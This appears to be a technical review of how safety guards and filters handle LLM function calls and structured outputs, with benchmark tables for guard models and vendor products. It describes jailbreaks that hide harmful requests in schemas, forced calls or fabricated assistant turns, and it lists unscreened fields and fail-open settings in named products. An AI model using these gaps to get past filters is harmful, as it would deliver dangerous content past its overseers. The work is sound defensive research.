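Zhang and colleagues' scoring of the attacks suggests the opposite. Their judge, GPT-4o, found harmful content in every reply counted as a successful attack. This shows that the harm was visible in the replies, but it isn't a fair test of an output guard, because a judge of this kind is usually given the harmful request and never has to let ordinary traffic through. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, likewise says that output guards are especially useful when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer, though the claim is general and appears on a page made in partnership with NVIDIA.

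Zhang and colleagues separately argue against output checks, partly on practical grounds. They say that checking every answer adds delay, cost and false alarms, and that major APIs such as OpenAI's and Gemini's often don't do it. This is hard to reconcile with their account of GPT-4o's baseline, which says that an external guardrail replaced the model's replies with stock refusals. The two claims are compatible if that guardrail checked only the request. But OpenAI's `content_filter` finish reason shows that its API filters at least some answers.

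Safety researchers sometimes run legitimate audits whose records contain harmful questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker can get a reply that looks just like such a record, so any filter that reads only the reply must either block the legitimate audit or let the attack through.

This is logically correct, since a classifier that reads only the reply must give identical replies the same label. But the argument assumes that the filter is meant to recognise the client's intentions. Most output filters have the simpler job of stopping dangerous content from leaving the system. Working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous in an audit record and in an attacker's reply, so a provider can reasonably block both.

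Blocking both would inconvenience safety researchers, but perhaps not many other people. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a diagram and don't measure error rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 replies in a million look like audit records and 90 of those come from real audits. Blocking all 100 would add 0.009 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The provider could also exempt researchers whose identity it has checked.

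A filter can also compare the reply with the request. If an auditor sends the model a harmful passage and the model repeats it, the auditor already had the text, whereas an attacker wants new text from the model. The comparison would distinguish some audits from attacks, but not audits that ask the model to write the harmful answer itself.

The argument also applies to chat, where a red-teamer and an attacker can send the same question and get the same answer, yet nobody concludes that chat filters are useless. The dispute therefore shows only that output filters can't determine a user's intent and will sometimes block legitimate safety work. No one has yet measured how many of the harmful replies in Zhang and colleagues' study an ordinary output guard would catch.

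### Why a guard trained on chat may misread JSON

Conversational guards classify a user prompt, an assistant reply or an exchange between the two, and their input templates have slots for these. A function-call argument is neither a prompt nor a normal reply, so the developer must decide how to submit it. One option is to paste the whole call into the assistant slot, where the guard will process it as an oddly punctuated message. Another is to extract the text fields and submit them one at a time.

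Guards built for agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) have the same problem in other forms. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested several in *ToolRosetta*. ShieldAgent's input had no place for the reasoning that the agent wrote before a call. Four guards, including ShieldAgent, accepted only a tool name with a set of arguments and rejected every action described in a sentence.

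JSON also changes the text itself. Here is a notes field from the calendar function as it might travel over the network:

```json
{"notes": "Caf\u00e9 at noon.\nBring the \"model bridge\"."}
```

The escape codes stand for an accented letter, a line break and two quotation marks. A guard would probably cope with a few of these in a long English paragraph. But some software writes every character outside the basic Latin alphabet as a code, so a note in Russian or Chinese can reach the guard entirely as codes. Any JSON parser turns the codes back into characters, but the developer has to run it before the guard.

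Short values such as "30 ml", "repeat twice" and "Alice" mean very little alone. If a schema splits a set of instructions into a list of steps, a guard that scores each step separately may classify every step as harmless, even though the whole list is harmful. Joining the values together fixes this but adds field names and punctuation that rarely occur in conversation.

The guard may also need the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guard with and without it. On AgentHarm, where the requests themselves are malicious, the guard caught 83% of the unsafe calls with the request and 76% without it. Removing the agent's written reasoning as well lowered detection by another 4.4 percentage points when the request was hidden, but caused no measurable drop when the guard had the request. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, hiding the request made no difference because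 the signs of harm are in the earlier tool results.

### Chat guards on tool calls

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these explanations that compares the same passages in chat and in function-call arguments. The closest evaluations use logs of agents at work and mostly count harmful actions, such as sending private data to a stranger, so they are only partly relevant to harmful prose in an argument.

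Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, labelled more than 7,000 steps from such logs as safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard had to judge each tool call before it ran, given the user's request and everything that had happened so far. The stricter of two scoring modes counted controversial steps as unsafe.

The steps come from three sources. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. In AgentDojo, the user's task is harmless, but a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions, which the agent may then follow. Agent Security Bench (ASB) contains several kinds of attack. The table shows the share of unsafe steps that each guard caught, followed by the share of safe steps that it wrongly flagged. The second figure is calculated here from the accuracy, recall and step counts that Mou and colleagues report.

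| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85% / 31% | 8% / 3% | 2% / 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |

The two chat guards, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, caught most of the unsafe steps in AgentHarm and very few elsewhere. On AgentDojo, Qwen3Guard classified 70.6% of the steps correctly, slightly below the 71.1% that a guard would score by never flagging anything.

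All three sources present tool calls in the same format, so the format alone can't explain this gap. AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious, and a chat guard can recognise them much as it would in conversation. In AgentDojo, the guard has to detect that a normal-looking call serves an instruction from someone other than the user. Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, with guards detecting requests stated openly in the schema but missing most of those that had to be pieced together. AgentHarm is probably the better guide for harmful prose in an argument, because the harm is in plain words.

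GPT-4o caught every unsafe step in AgentDojo, but it also flagged 540 of the 868 safe steps. On detection rate alone, it beats TS-Guard, which missed about a tenth of the unsafe steps but wrongly flagged only 7% of the safe ones. TS-Guard is Mou and colleagues' own model, and they trained it partly on other ASB tasks, so its ASB result somewhat overstates its performance.

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that training is responsible. It measures guards by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. On ATBench, a collection of long agent logs, Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3 out of 100 and the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 9.8. Unless most of their flags were wrong, these scores mean the guards caught roughly one unsafe log in twenty. The same Qwen3Guard model scored between 66 and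 86 on ordinary prompts and replies.

Pham and colleagues then took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each as a prompt, a reply, a longer conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They trained the small Qwen3Guard on all of these, with one extra objective that pushed it to treat versions of the same case alike and another for confidence. Its ATBench score rose from 9.8 to 66.4, close to GPT-5.2's 66.5, while its scores on prompts and replies fell by an average of only 0.35 points. Training on the same data without the two extra objectives raised the ATBench score to 46.7.

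A very small model can learn to judge agent logs, and its poor starting score mostly reflected what it had seen before this training. The training logs were synthetic, though. ATBench also differs from chat in both its format and its kinds of harm, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning to read tool logs and how much from learning about new harms.

The guards' confidence scores were also unreliable on unfamiliar formats. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between a guard's stated confidence and its accuracy. For the small Qwen3Guard, the gap was 2 to 9 percentage points on prompts and replies but 49 points on ATBench. Many deployers block a message when the guard is confident and send doubtful cases to a person. A gap this large makes that sorting unreliable, because the guard can be confident and wrong. After the new training, the gap on ATBench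 was 8 points.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, suggests that detecting faults in tool calls depends more on skill with structured data than on resistance to jailbreaks. It tested 13 general language models and seven specialised guards on over 1,000 tool-call logs, made by using code to insert one fault at a specific point in each log of a successful, harmless task. Performance correlated strongly with scores on tests of handling structured data (ρ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. The general models consistently did better than the specialised guards.

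However, Chen and colleagues used a test that favours this result. Only some of its 12 kinds of fault are safety risks, such as leaked passwords. Others are engineering errors that a safety guard has no reason to flag, such as an unrequested extra argument or a call to an outdated version of a tool. A correlation across 20 models also can't show that better JSON skills would make any one guard safer.

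### The same call as JSON, Python and a shell command

Demirkiran and Ernstberger isolated the effect of a tool call's format on guard models' verdicts. They took 1,938 steps from Mou and colleagues' AgentDojo and AgentHarm sets and used a program to rewrite each tool call as a line of Python and as a shell command. The program then parsed each new version to check that it gave back exactly the same tool and arguments. The request, the history and the correct label stayed the same, so a guard that changed its verdict was reacting to how the call was written. As a control, they also measured how often verdicts changed when they added only blank space.

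The table shows AgentDojo results for seven of the eleven guards tested. The last two columns give changes in percentage points when a JSON call became a shell command.

| Guard | False alarms, JSON | Change in false alarms | Change in unsafe calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
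| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Format can change a guard's verdict. When the 868 harmless calls appeared as shell commands, TS-Guard blocked 196 that it had previously allowed. Converting calls to Python increased its false alarms by about a quarter as much. The format changes mainly made guards block more harmless calls, and most guards caught about as many unsafe calls as before, or more.

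The two leading general models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were nearly unaffected, and so was StepGuard, a small specialised guard. StepGuard and TS-Guard were both trained on JSON calls, so training on JSON doesn't necessarily make a guard fragile. StepGuard's training data paired different actions in the same context, which may have trained it to judge calls by what they do, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five specialised guards are too few to identify the cause. Three of the five, Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, were also tested outside their intended task, which is normally to judge whole plans or logs. The study didn't include conversational guards such as Llama Guard 3, so it doesn't show how much format contributes to their failures.

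For simple rewritten calls like these, a short parser can restore the original JSON before the guard reads it, so the guard gives the same verdict as it did on the original. This would not work for arbitrary code, where the effect of a call may depend on the rest of the program.

Even the lowest false-alarm rates add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly flags 8% of harmless calls, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on the JSON version, and its errors are independent, it has an 81% chance of stopping an agent at least once in 20 harmless calls. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 1%, the chance is 18%. On AgentHarm, the two models' false-alarm rates were higher, at 28% and 17%.

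*StepGuard* (2026), the paper that introduced that guard, analyzes its errors. Of 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% were cases in which the agent had safely handled something suspicious that appeared earlier. The 268 missed cases had more varied causes. In 17.5% of them, the guard misidentified what a tool does or failed to detect a malicious use of it.

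## How deployers extend classification to tool calls and structured fields

Vendors sell two kinds of "guardrails" for tool calls. Some check whether a call has the right form, and others classify its contents.

### Valid form and harmful content

NeMo Guardrails, a software library that sits between an application and a model, checks the form of function calls. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that the library compares each call with the functions the application declared. It blocks calls to undeclared functions, calls whose arguments don't fit the schema, and calls that pass arguments to a function that takes none. It runs these checks locally, without a second model, and blocks the request if it can't parse the call.

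Schema validation catches faults such as a model inventing a `delete_database` function or leaving out a required city. But the calendar function `book_event` declares its notes field as a string, so a harmful paragraph in that field passes validation.

Schema validation helps even less when the API client is the attacker, because the client writes the schema and constrained decoding already makes the arguments fit it.

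LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* allows or denies calls by function name, with a default for names that no rule covers. A deployer can use it to forbid an email function altogether, but not to separate harmless emails from harmful ones.

Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls* describes rules that check content. One rule blocks a call to `send_email` if the body contains a location. In the example, it blocks an email the model wrote asking Alice to meet at a street address in Zurich. A check of the call's form alone would pass it, because the function is permitted and both arguments are strings. Similar rules can run a moderation classifier on an argument or on a tool's result. Each rule covers only the arguments it names, so catching a location in the subject line would require another rule.

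### From a JSON object to the guard's input

A more general approach is to collect all the text in a call and classify it together, in the following steps:

1. Hold the reply and parse it. In OpenAI's Chat Completions format, the arguments are a string that itself contains JSON, so the code has to parse the reply and then parse the arguments.
2. Go through the whole object, including lists and objects inside other objects, and collect every value with its field name. The parser has already turned escape codes back into ordinary characters.
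3. Add the function's name and description, along with the field descriptions and fixed values from the schema.
4. Add the conversation, including any prefill.
5. Send the result to the guard as one text.
6. Release the call if the guard passes it, and block the call otherwise.

Step 2 takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def collect(value, path=""):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        for name, item in value.items():
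            yield from collect(item, f"{path}/{name}")
    elif isinstance(value, list):
        for item in value:
            yield from collect(item, path)
    else:
        yield path, str(value)
```

The last line also keeps numbers, because "30" can matter when the next field contains "ml". For the calendar booking, the guard's input could then look like this:

```text
Request: Put the science fair in my calendar and note who brings what.
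Function: book_event (adds an event to the user's calendar)
name: Science fair
date: Friday
participants: Alice; Bob
notes: Meet at the north entrance at 9.30. Bob brings the model
bridge, Alice the poster and the spare batteries.
```

This is closer than the original JSON to the prose that a conversational guard was trained on. It also contains text the client wrote, and a guard built on a language model might follow instructions hidden in that text, so the developer should mark everything after the labels as material to classify.

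Sample code from vendors doesn't always cover these steps. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* gives developers a hook, a piece of code that runs before each tool call. The hook sends top-level string arguments to a guardrail on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, and cancels the call if the guardrail flags one. It skips other arguments, so in `book_event` it would check the notes but not the list of participants. If a developer moved the notes into a `details` object, it would skip them too.

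The AWS hook also sends each string alone, without its field name or the conversation. It submits the arguments under the guardrail's input policies, although the model wrote them, so a filter the deployer set up only for model outputs would not run. A developer who copies the sample should change all of this.

The hook runs inside the application, after the model's reply has arrived. This works for a company that runs an agent on its own server, because its users don't receive the arguments directly. It doesn't help a provider that sells API access, because the client already has the harmful text and can delete the hook. Such a provider has to run the check on its own servers before it releases the reply.

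OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also lets developers check tool calls. According to OpenAI's *runToolInputGuardrails*, developers can supply guardrails that receive the function's name and its arguments as a string, and return either "allow" or "reject" with a message. Developers have to write or choose the classifier and parse the string for it.

### Why filters block the whole call

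In ordinary text, a filter can replace personal data, such as a name or phone number, with a placeholder and release the rest. Bedrock can do this, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, and so can Fiddler's guardrail for the LiteLLM gateway. But when Fiddler finds personal data or a password in a function-call argument, it always blocks the call, even if the deployer has chosen redaction. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* gives the example of an email function. If the filter replaced the recipient with `[REDACTED EMAIL_ADDRESS]`, the application would try to send the message to that placeholder.

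Redaction can also break the JSON. A filter that cuts characters out of the raw text may remove a quotation mark or part of an escape sequence, and the application then can't parse the object. Parsing the JSON before redacting avoids this, but the placeholder that replaces the redacted text may still violate the schema, for example if the field accepts only a date or one of several fixed values.

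Deployers have a further reason to block the whole response when it contains harmful instructions, because removing one flagged step from a list of ten still gives the reader the other nine. The guard may also have flagged the list because of what the steps describe together, in which case no single field is the right one to remove.

The application then has to handle the missing call. AWS's hook cancels the call and gives the agent a short message in its place. NeMo Guardrails returns one message for a blocked call and another for an internal error, so that the application can retry only when a retry makes sense.

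### Arguments that arrive in pieces

Many applications stream replies, receiving the text in fragments while the model is still generating it. A fragment of a function call might be `{"notes": "Meet at the no`, which isn't valid JSON and gives a guard only part of a sentence to classify. If the application passes on each fragment immediately, harmful text can reach the reader before the guard has classified it.

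NeMo Guardrails streams ordinary text as it arrives but holds back the fragments of a function call. Once the call is complete, the library validates it and sends it as the final piece, or sends an error instead. A guard that classifies content could do the same. Waiting for the complete call usually adds little delay, since a program can't, for example, book an event until it has the whole object. The delay is more noticeable when the argument is a long document and a person is watching it appear.

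For ordinary text, AWS lets the client choose whether Bedrock finishes checking each piece before releasing it or sends the text while the check runs in the background. The second mode is faster but can show the reader text that the guardrail then flags.

A guard can also classify the reply as the model writes it and stop the stream as soon as it flags something. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier of this kind, built by Anthropic researchers, on about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. They cut each blocked reply at the token that triggered the classifier and asked a language model whether the text before the cut was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. This rate was measured in chat and could be higher for function-call arguments, which often start with the content itself, without an introduction that gives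 the classifier time to react.

Bugs in the software around the classifier can also let flagged text through. When outside testers attacked an earlier version, a bug let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The bug made one tester's method look at first like a universal jailbreak.

### One check or ten

A developer can classify each field separately or the whole object at once. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless strings, and a harmless call has ten text fields. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guard flags at least one field is

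1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%.

Checking the fields separately therefore makes false alarms about ten times as common per call.

The errors are probably not independent, because the fields of one call share a subject. A hospital's drug order might trigger the guard in several fields, while most other calls trigger it in none. The rate per call then falls between 0.1% and 1%. To guarantee 0.1% per call, the developer would have to lower the rate per field to 0.01%. That would require a stricter threshold for flagging, so the guard would miss more harmful fields.

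Checking the whole object once avoids multiplying false positives across its strings. If the guard is as accurate on whole objects as on single strings, it flags 0.1% of harmless calls. Checking the whole object also keeps the context, so the guard can recognise instructions that a schema has split into short steps. However, two harmful sentences in a 5,000-word object may have little effect on the label.

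Long objects can also exceed a guard's length limit. Fiddler checks up to 50,000 characters per request by default. It blocks function-call arguments that exceed the limit, but its default setting allows message text beyond the limit through unchecked.

A reasonable compromise is to check the whole object and then check each long free-text field again by itself. In `book_event`, only the notes field is long, so there are two checks and the false-alarm rate is at most 0.2%.

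Deployers can also respond to a flag in one field by running a second, closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system like this for chat. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more, and the system as a whole flags 0.05%. If the first check in a similar system for function calls wrongly flagged 1% of harmless fields, about 9.6% of harmless ten-field calls would go to the second check. If that check wrongly flagged 1% of them, the overall false-positive rate would be just under 0.1%. The real rate would probably be higher, since the second classifier is more likely to wrongly flag calls that the first one did.

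These calculations require a false-alarm rate measured on function calls. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds using WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and a threshold that flags 0.1% of those conversations may flag a much larger share of a company's database queries. The deployer should measure the rate on a large sample of its own harmless calls. In a sample of 1,000, rates of 0.1% and 0.3% would produce one and three false alarms on average, which are too few to tell the rates apart.

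### What each vendor's product reads

The table shows which fields the vendors' documents covered in late 2026. "On request" means the deployer has to switch on the check or write it. "Not stated" means the vendor documents discussed here don't mention the field.

| Product | Schema for the reply | Function definitions | Arguments | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, model used directly | Not stated | Not stated | No tool-call check | No tool-result check |
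| Azure, agents (preview) | Not stated | Not stated | On request | On request |
| Amazon Bedrock, Converse API | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, Gemini | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, supported tool servers | Not stated | Not stated | On request | On request |
| OpenAI moderation service | If the developer submits it | If the developer submits it | If the developer submits it | If the developer submits it |
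| OpenAI Agents SDK, tool input guardrails | Not stated | Not stated | On request, with the developer's own check | Not stated |
| NeMo Guardrails, tool checks | Not stated | Form only | On request, form only | On request, form only |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | No | No | Yes, for personal data and secrets | Not guaranteed |

According to AWS, a guardrail attached to a Converse request doesn't evaluate function descriptions, their schemas, the arguments the model writes or the results the application sends back. This applies to every filter, including those for harmful content and personal data.

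Bedrock's guardrail does evaluate ordinary text, with exceptions that the client controls. If the client wraps part of a message in a field called `guardContent`, the guardrail generally ignores the unwrapped messages. It evaluates the system text only if the client wraps that too. A developer might wrap just the newest message to avoid checking old ones again, but this also skips any earlier assistant messages that the client made up. AWS describes this behavior in its documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud and warns that features can vary by region.

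Deployers can fill these gaps on Bedrock by sending the text to a guardrail themselves, as AWS's hook does. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) reports that deployers can also attach guardrails to AgentCore Policy, another AWS product, and block requests at a gateway.

Microsoft Azure lets developers scan content at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. Developers who use a model directly get only the input and output checks. Microsoft defines the output as the final completion returned to the user, so it is unclear whether the output check covers the arguments of a direct function call.

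Azure doesn't automatically check an agent's tool calls or their results. In Microsoft's example, a deployer sets a violence filter only on an agent's input and output, so Azure doesn't scan the tool calls or their results for violence. The agent's guardrail also replaces the one on the underlying model, so a strict setting on the model doesn't carry over.

Google Cloud's screening service, Model Armor, can check prompts and responses for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* doesn't specify whether function calls count as part of the response, or whether function definitions and schemas count as part of the prompt. The page therefore doesn't answer Wu and colleagues' question about Google's filtering, two years after their test. Coverage is clearer for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services.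 Model Armor checks both tool calls and responses for these tools, but only on Google Cloud's own supported servers.

A filter's settings matter as much as which fields it screens. When a deployer turns on Model Armor for a whole project, it records violations by default but doesn't block them. If the service is unreachable or has an internal error, Google Cloud lets the request continue unscreened.

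Other products handle such failures differently. NeMo Guardrails blocks the request. Fiddler has two settings with opposite defaults. If the gateway can't reach Fiddler, it blocks the request, but if Fiddler's detector times out, the request goes through. The gateway can't detect the timeout because Fiddler still returns a normal success code.

OpenAI's moderation service can be used as a standalone classifier that labels any text a developer submits, including tool calls and structured fields. When Zhang and colleagues submitted schemas to it, it detected most of the openly harmful ones.

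The tool checks in NeMo Guardrails run only on an experimental engine that the developer has to switch on. The library confirms that each tool result belongs to an earlier call and has the right structure, but NVIDIA says it doesn't check whether the content is safe. The library's ordinary output filters skip any reply that contains only function calls, which is what a forced call typically produces.

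Misspelling a check's name in the configuration can also disable NeMo's tool checks. The library may switch back to its older engine, which doesn't have them, and only log a warning. An optional setting makes the library stop with an error instead.

Deployers can test coverage with a harmless topic. AWS's sample guardrail, for example, blocks conversations about heavy metal music. A tester could set up the same rule and put a request for heavy metal songs in a chat message, a function description, a schema, a nested list in the arguments and a tool result. If the guardrail blocks the request in chat but not in another field, the tester can check whether that field is being classified.

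Such tests are worth repeating after every software update. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can be as effective as a jailbreak, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the surrounding code fails. Every parser and stream buffer that a deployer adds for function calls can introduce such a bug.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its filters work, but its two main papers contain little about function calls. The filters are called constitutional classifiers because their training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic uses language models to generate harmful and harmless conversations from the list, then trains the classifiers to distinguish them. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they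 provide little evidence about other harmful text, whatever field it appears in.

The first version had one classifier for the input and another for the output. In an automated test on chemical weapons questions, it raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to more than 95%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers tested only a chatbot with preset questions, and that the classifiers' robustness in other settings is an open question.

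They also report that before building the classifiers, they tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but what it learned did not transfer reliably from text to code. Although a classifier is a different kind of safeguard, its performance on JSON also needs separate testing.

The second paper gives good evidence for classifying a reply together with the request, though it doesn't mention function calls, schemas or tool results. People who attacked the first version found that they could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking input, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the input. A schema can also divide a request between fields, so an exchange classifier should help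 there too.

The human tests also indicate that the newer systems are probably stronger, but they found too few weaknesses to show by how much. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design, two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the older design's rate, the tests of the two newer systems would each have found about four.

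The final system's first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. At each token *t*, it computes a score *z*ₜ for how harmful the exchange appears so far. In training, it averages the scores over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Averaging stops one odd token from setting off an alarm. In use, the system relies on a similar running average that takes less memory. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The two make fairly different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

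A probe could suit function calls well because the model has activations for every token it writes, whether the API later puts that token in the chat text or in an argument. A probe on those activations could cover every field without any code to collect the fields. It would also be less prone to dilution than a single label for a long object, because a harmful passage raises the running score wherever it occurs. A field of only three or four tokens might still change the average too little to be detected.

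Its training method also addresses a problem that JSON would make worse. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Suppose a harmful and a harmless call to the same function both begin with the same braces and field names. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token by

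*w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ / τ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can treat the shared opening as harmless and react when the harmful text begins.

Neither paper states whether Anthropic runs the probe on function-call arguments. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on exchanges between a user and an assistant and set its threshold on chat, so its accuracy on arguments is unknown even if Anthropic does run it on them.

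## Defences inside the model, the decoder and the API

A filter catches harmful text that the model has already written, whereas a refusal keeps the model from writing it. Forced calls, enforced schemas and prefills all make refusing harder. API designers, developers, model trainers and the people who write decoding software can each restore part of the model's ability to refuse.

### A refusal that doesn't have to fit the schema

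OpenAI returns refusals separately from structured replies, because a refusal may not follow the client's schema. The refusal appears in the message's `refusal` field in Chat Completions, and as a content item of type `refusal` in the newer Responses API. Code can check for a refusal before parsing the JSON, so it doesn't have to search the structured fields for refusal text.

Developers have little extra work to do. Their code has to handle a complete object, a refusal, a reply that the content filter stopped and a reply that reached the length limit. The last two can leave unfinished JSON.

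The refusal field helps only if the model uses it. OpenAI has offered structured outputs since GPT-4o, yet Zhang and colleagues' fixed-value attack nearly always succeeded on that model. OpenAI describes in its guide how to detect a refusal but not how the decoder lets the model leave the schema, so it is unclear whether the model can still leave it once the client's fixed text is in the reply.

Anthropic's `refusal` stop reason comes from safety classifiers rather than the model, so a developer who supports both companies' models should record the two signals separately.

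Deployers can also build a refusal into the schema itself. For the calendar function, a declined request could look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "declined",
  "reason": "I can't help with this request.",
  "event": null
}
```

OpenAI's models generate fields in the order the schema lists them, so if `status` came last, the model would write the whole event, including the notes, before it reached the field where it could decline.

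Chen, Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests suggest that this can work, since several of the stronger models gave far fewer harmful answers once the prompt offered an option to refuse. OpenAI recommends something similar for harmless input that doesn't fit the schema, such as a message with no event in it. The model will otherwise try to fill in the fields and may invent the contents. A developer can tell it to return empty values instead, preferably with a different status from "declined" so that the two cases can be told apart in the logs.

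### Restricting what the client can set

Including a refusal option in the schema doesn't protect against an API client who writes the schema, because that client can leave the option out. Providers can instead restrict what clients control.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting the model always decide whether to call a function. In their tests, the attack succeeded far less often when they stopped forcing the call. Developers would then need more precise prompts to get the call they want. Anthropic has already disallowed forced calls on several of its newest models, just as it has withdrawn prefill. But Liu and colleagues found that function calls weakened refusals even when the model was free to answer in text, so removing forced calls is only a partial defence.

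Fixed schemas remove more of the attacker's control. If a developer stores the function definitions on the server and never accepts them from the user's browser, an end user can't write a harmful request into them. A provider can't impose fixed schemas on everyone, because customers pay for the ability to define their own, but it could look for unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues propose flagging schemas that contain a lot of fixed text relative to their structure, or whose text has little to do with the prompt. These checks would take little compute, but a shop's product catalogue also contains a lot of fixed text and would probably trigger them.

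Liu and colleagues also recommend that servers authenticate the conversation history. Their attack relied partly on earlier turns that the client had made up. A provider could store each reply, or attach a cryptographic signature to it, and reject any request whose assistant messages don't match the stored copy or signature. Anthropic already requires an exact match in its narrow exception for retrying a declined reply on another model.

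Applying the rule to every request would break some legitimate uses. Developers write sample assistant messages to show the model what they want, and they carry over conversations from other companies' models. The provider also can't verify tool results in the same way, because the client's software produces them. It can confirm that a result answers a real call, but not that the content is genuine.

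### A warning in the function description

Developers can add a safety instruction without waiting for the provider. Wu and colleagues tested a short instruction to the model to check whether the function was safe before calling it, and to put an apology in the argument if it was harmful. They placed it at the end of either the user message or the function description, then repeated their attack on the same 50 requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within five tries.

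| Position of the warning | GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| End of the user message | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| End of the function description | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning's position mattered only for GPT-4o, which complied with 25 requests when the warning was in the user message and none when it was in the function description. The description is closer to the argument the model is about to write, and OpenAI places it with the system text. Either fact could explain the difference, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the cause.

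These results also show that the models could recognise the requests as harmful and refuse them inside a forced call, but mostly needed a reminder and a place to write the refusal.

Wu and colleagues tested the warning against only one fixed attack text, written without the warning in mind. An attacker who knew about the warning could write a description that argued against it. Wu and colleagues also didn't test any harmless calls. A model that put an apology in every argument would have an attack success rate of 0% too, so the table doesn't show whether the model is still usable with the warning.

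### An instruction to examine the whole interaction

Liu and colleagues tested a longer instruction, FCGuard, and did measure its drawbacks. It goes in the system text and tells the model to look for harmful intent in everything it has received, including the conversation history, function definitions, arguments and tool results. It also lists common disguises, such as presenting a harmful request as a test or as authorised work. The table shows success rates on SafeBench-Tiny with and without the instruction.

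| Model | Wu and colleagues' attack | Liu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% → 80% | 100% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 84% | 100% → 86% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84% → 4% | 100% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% → 44% | 100% → 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 0% | 98% → 0% |

FCGuard depends on the model's own ability to recognise the attack. It stopped Liu and colleagues' attack completely on two models and mostly on a third, but barely weakened it on the other three. On GPT-4o, FCGuard left Wu and colleagues' attack with an 80% success rate, although their own warning had cut it to zero. The two teams used different requests and judges, but a gap this wide suggests that a warning's wording and position matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues' warning also told the model exactly where to put its apology.

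FCGuard reduced the attack's success rate to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more ordinary reminder, also placed in the system text, told the model only to check whether the user's prompt was harmful, and the attack still succeeded on 82% of requests. Adding a 512-token length limit, the least random sampling setting and a separate classifier for incoming requests to this reminder lowered the rate only to 78%.

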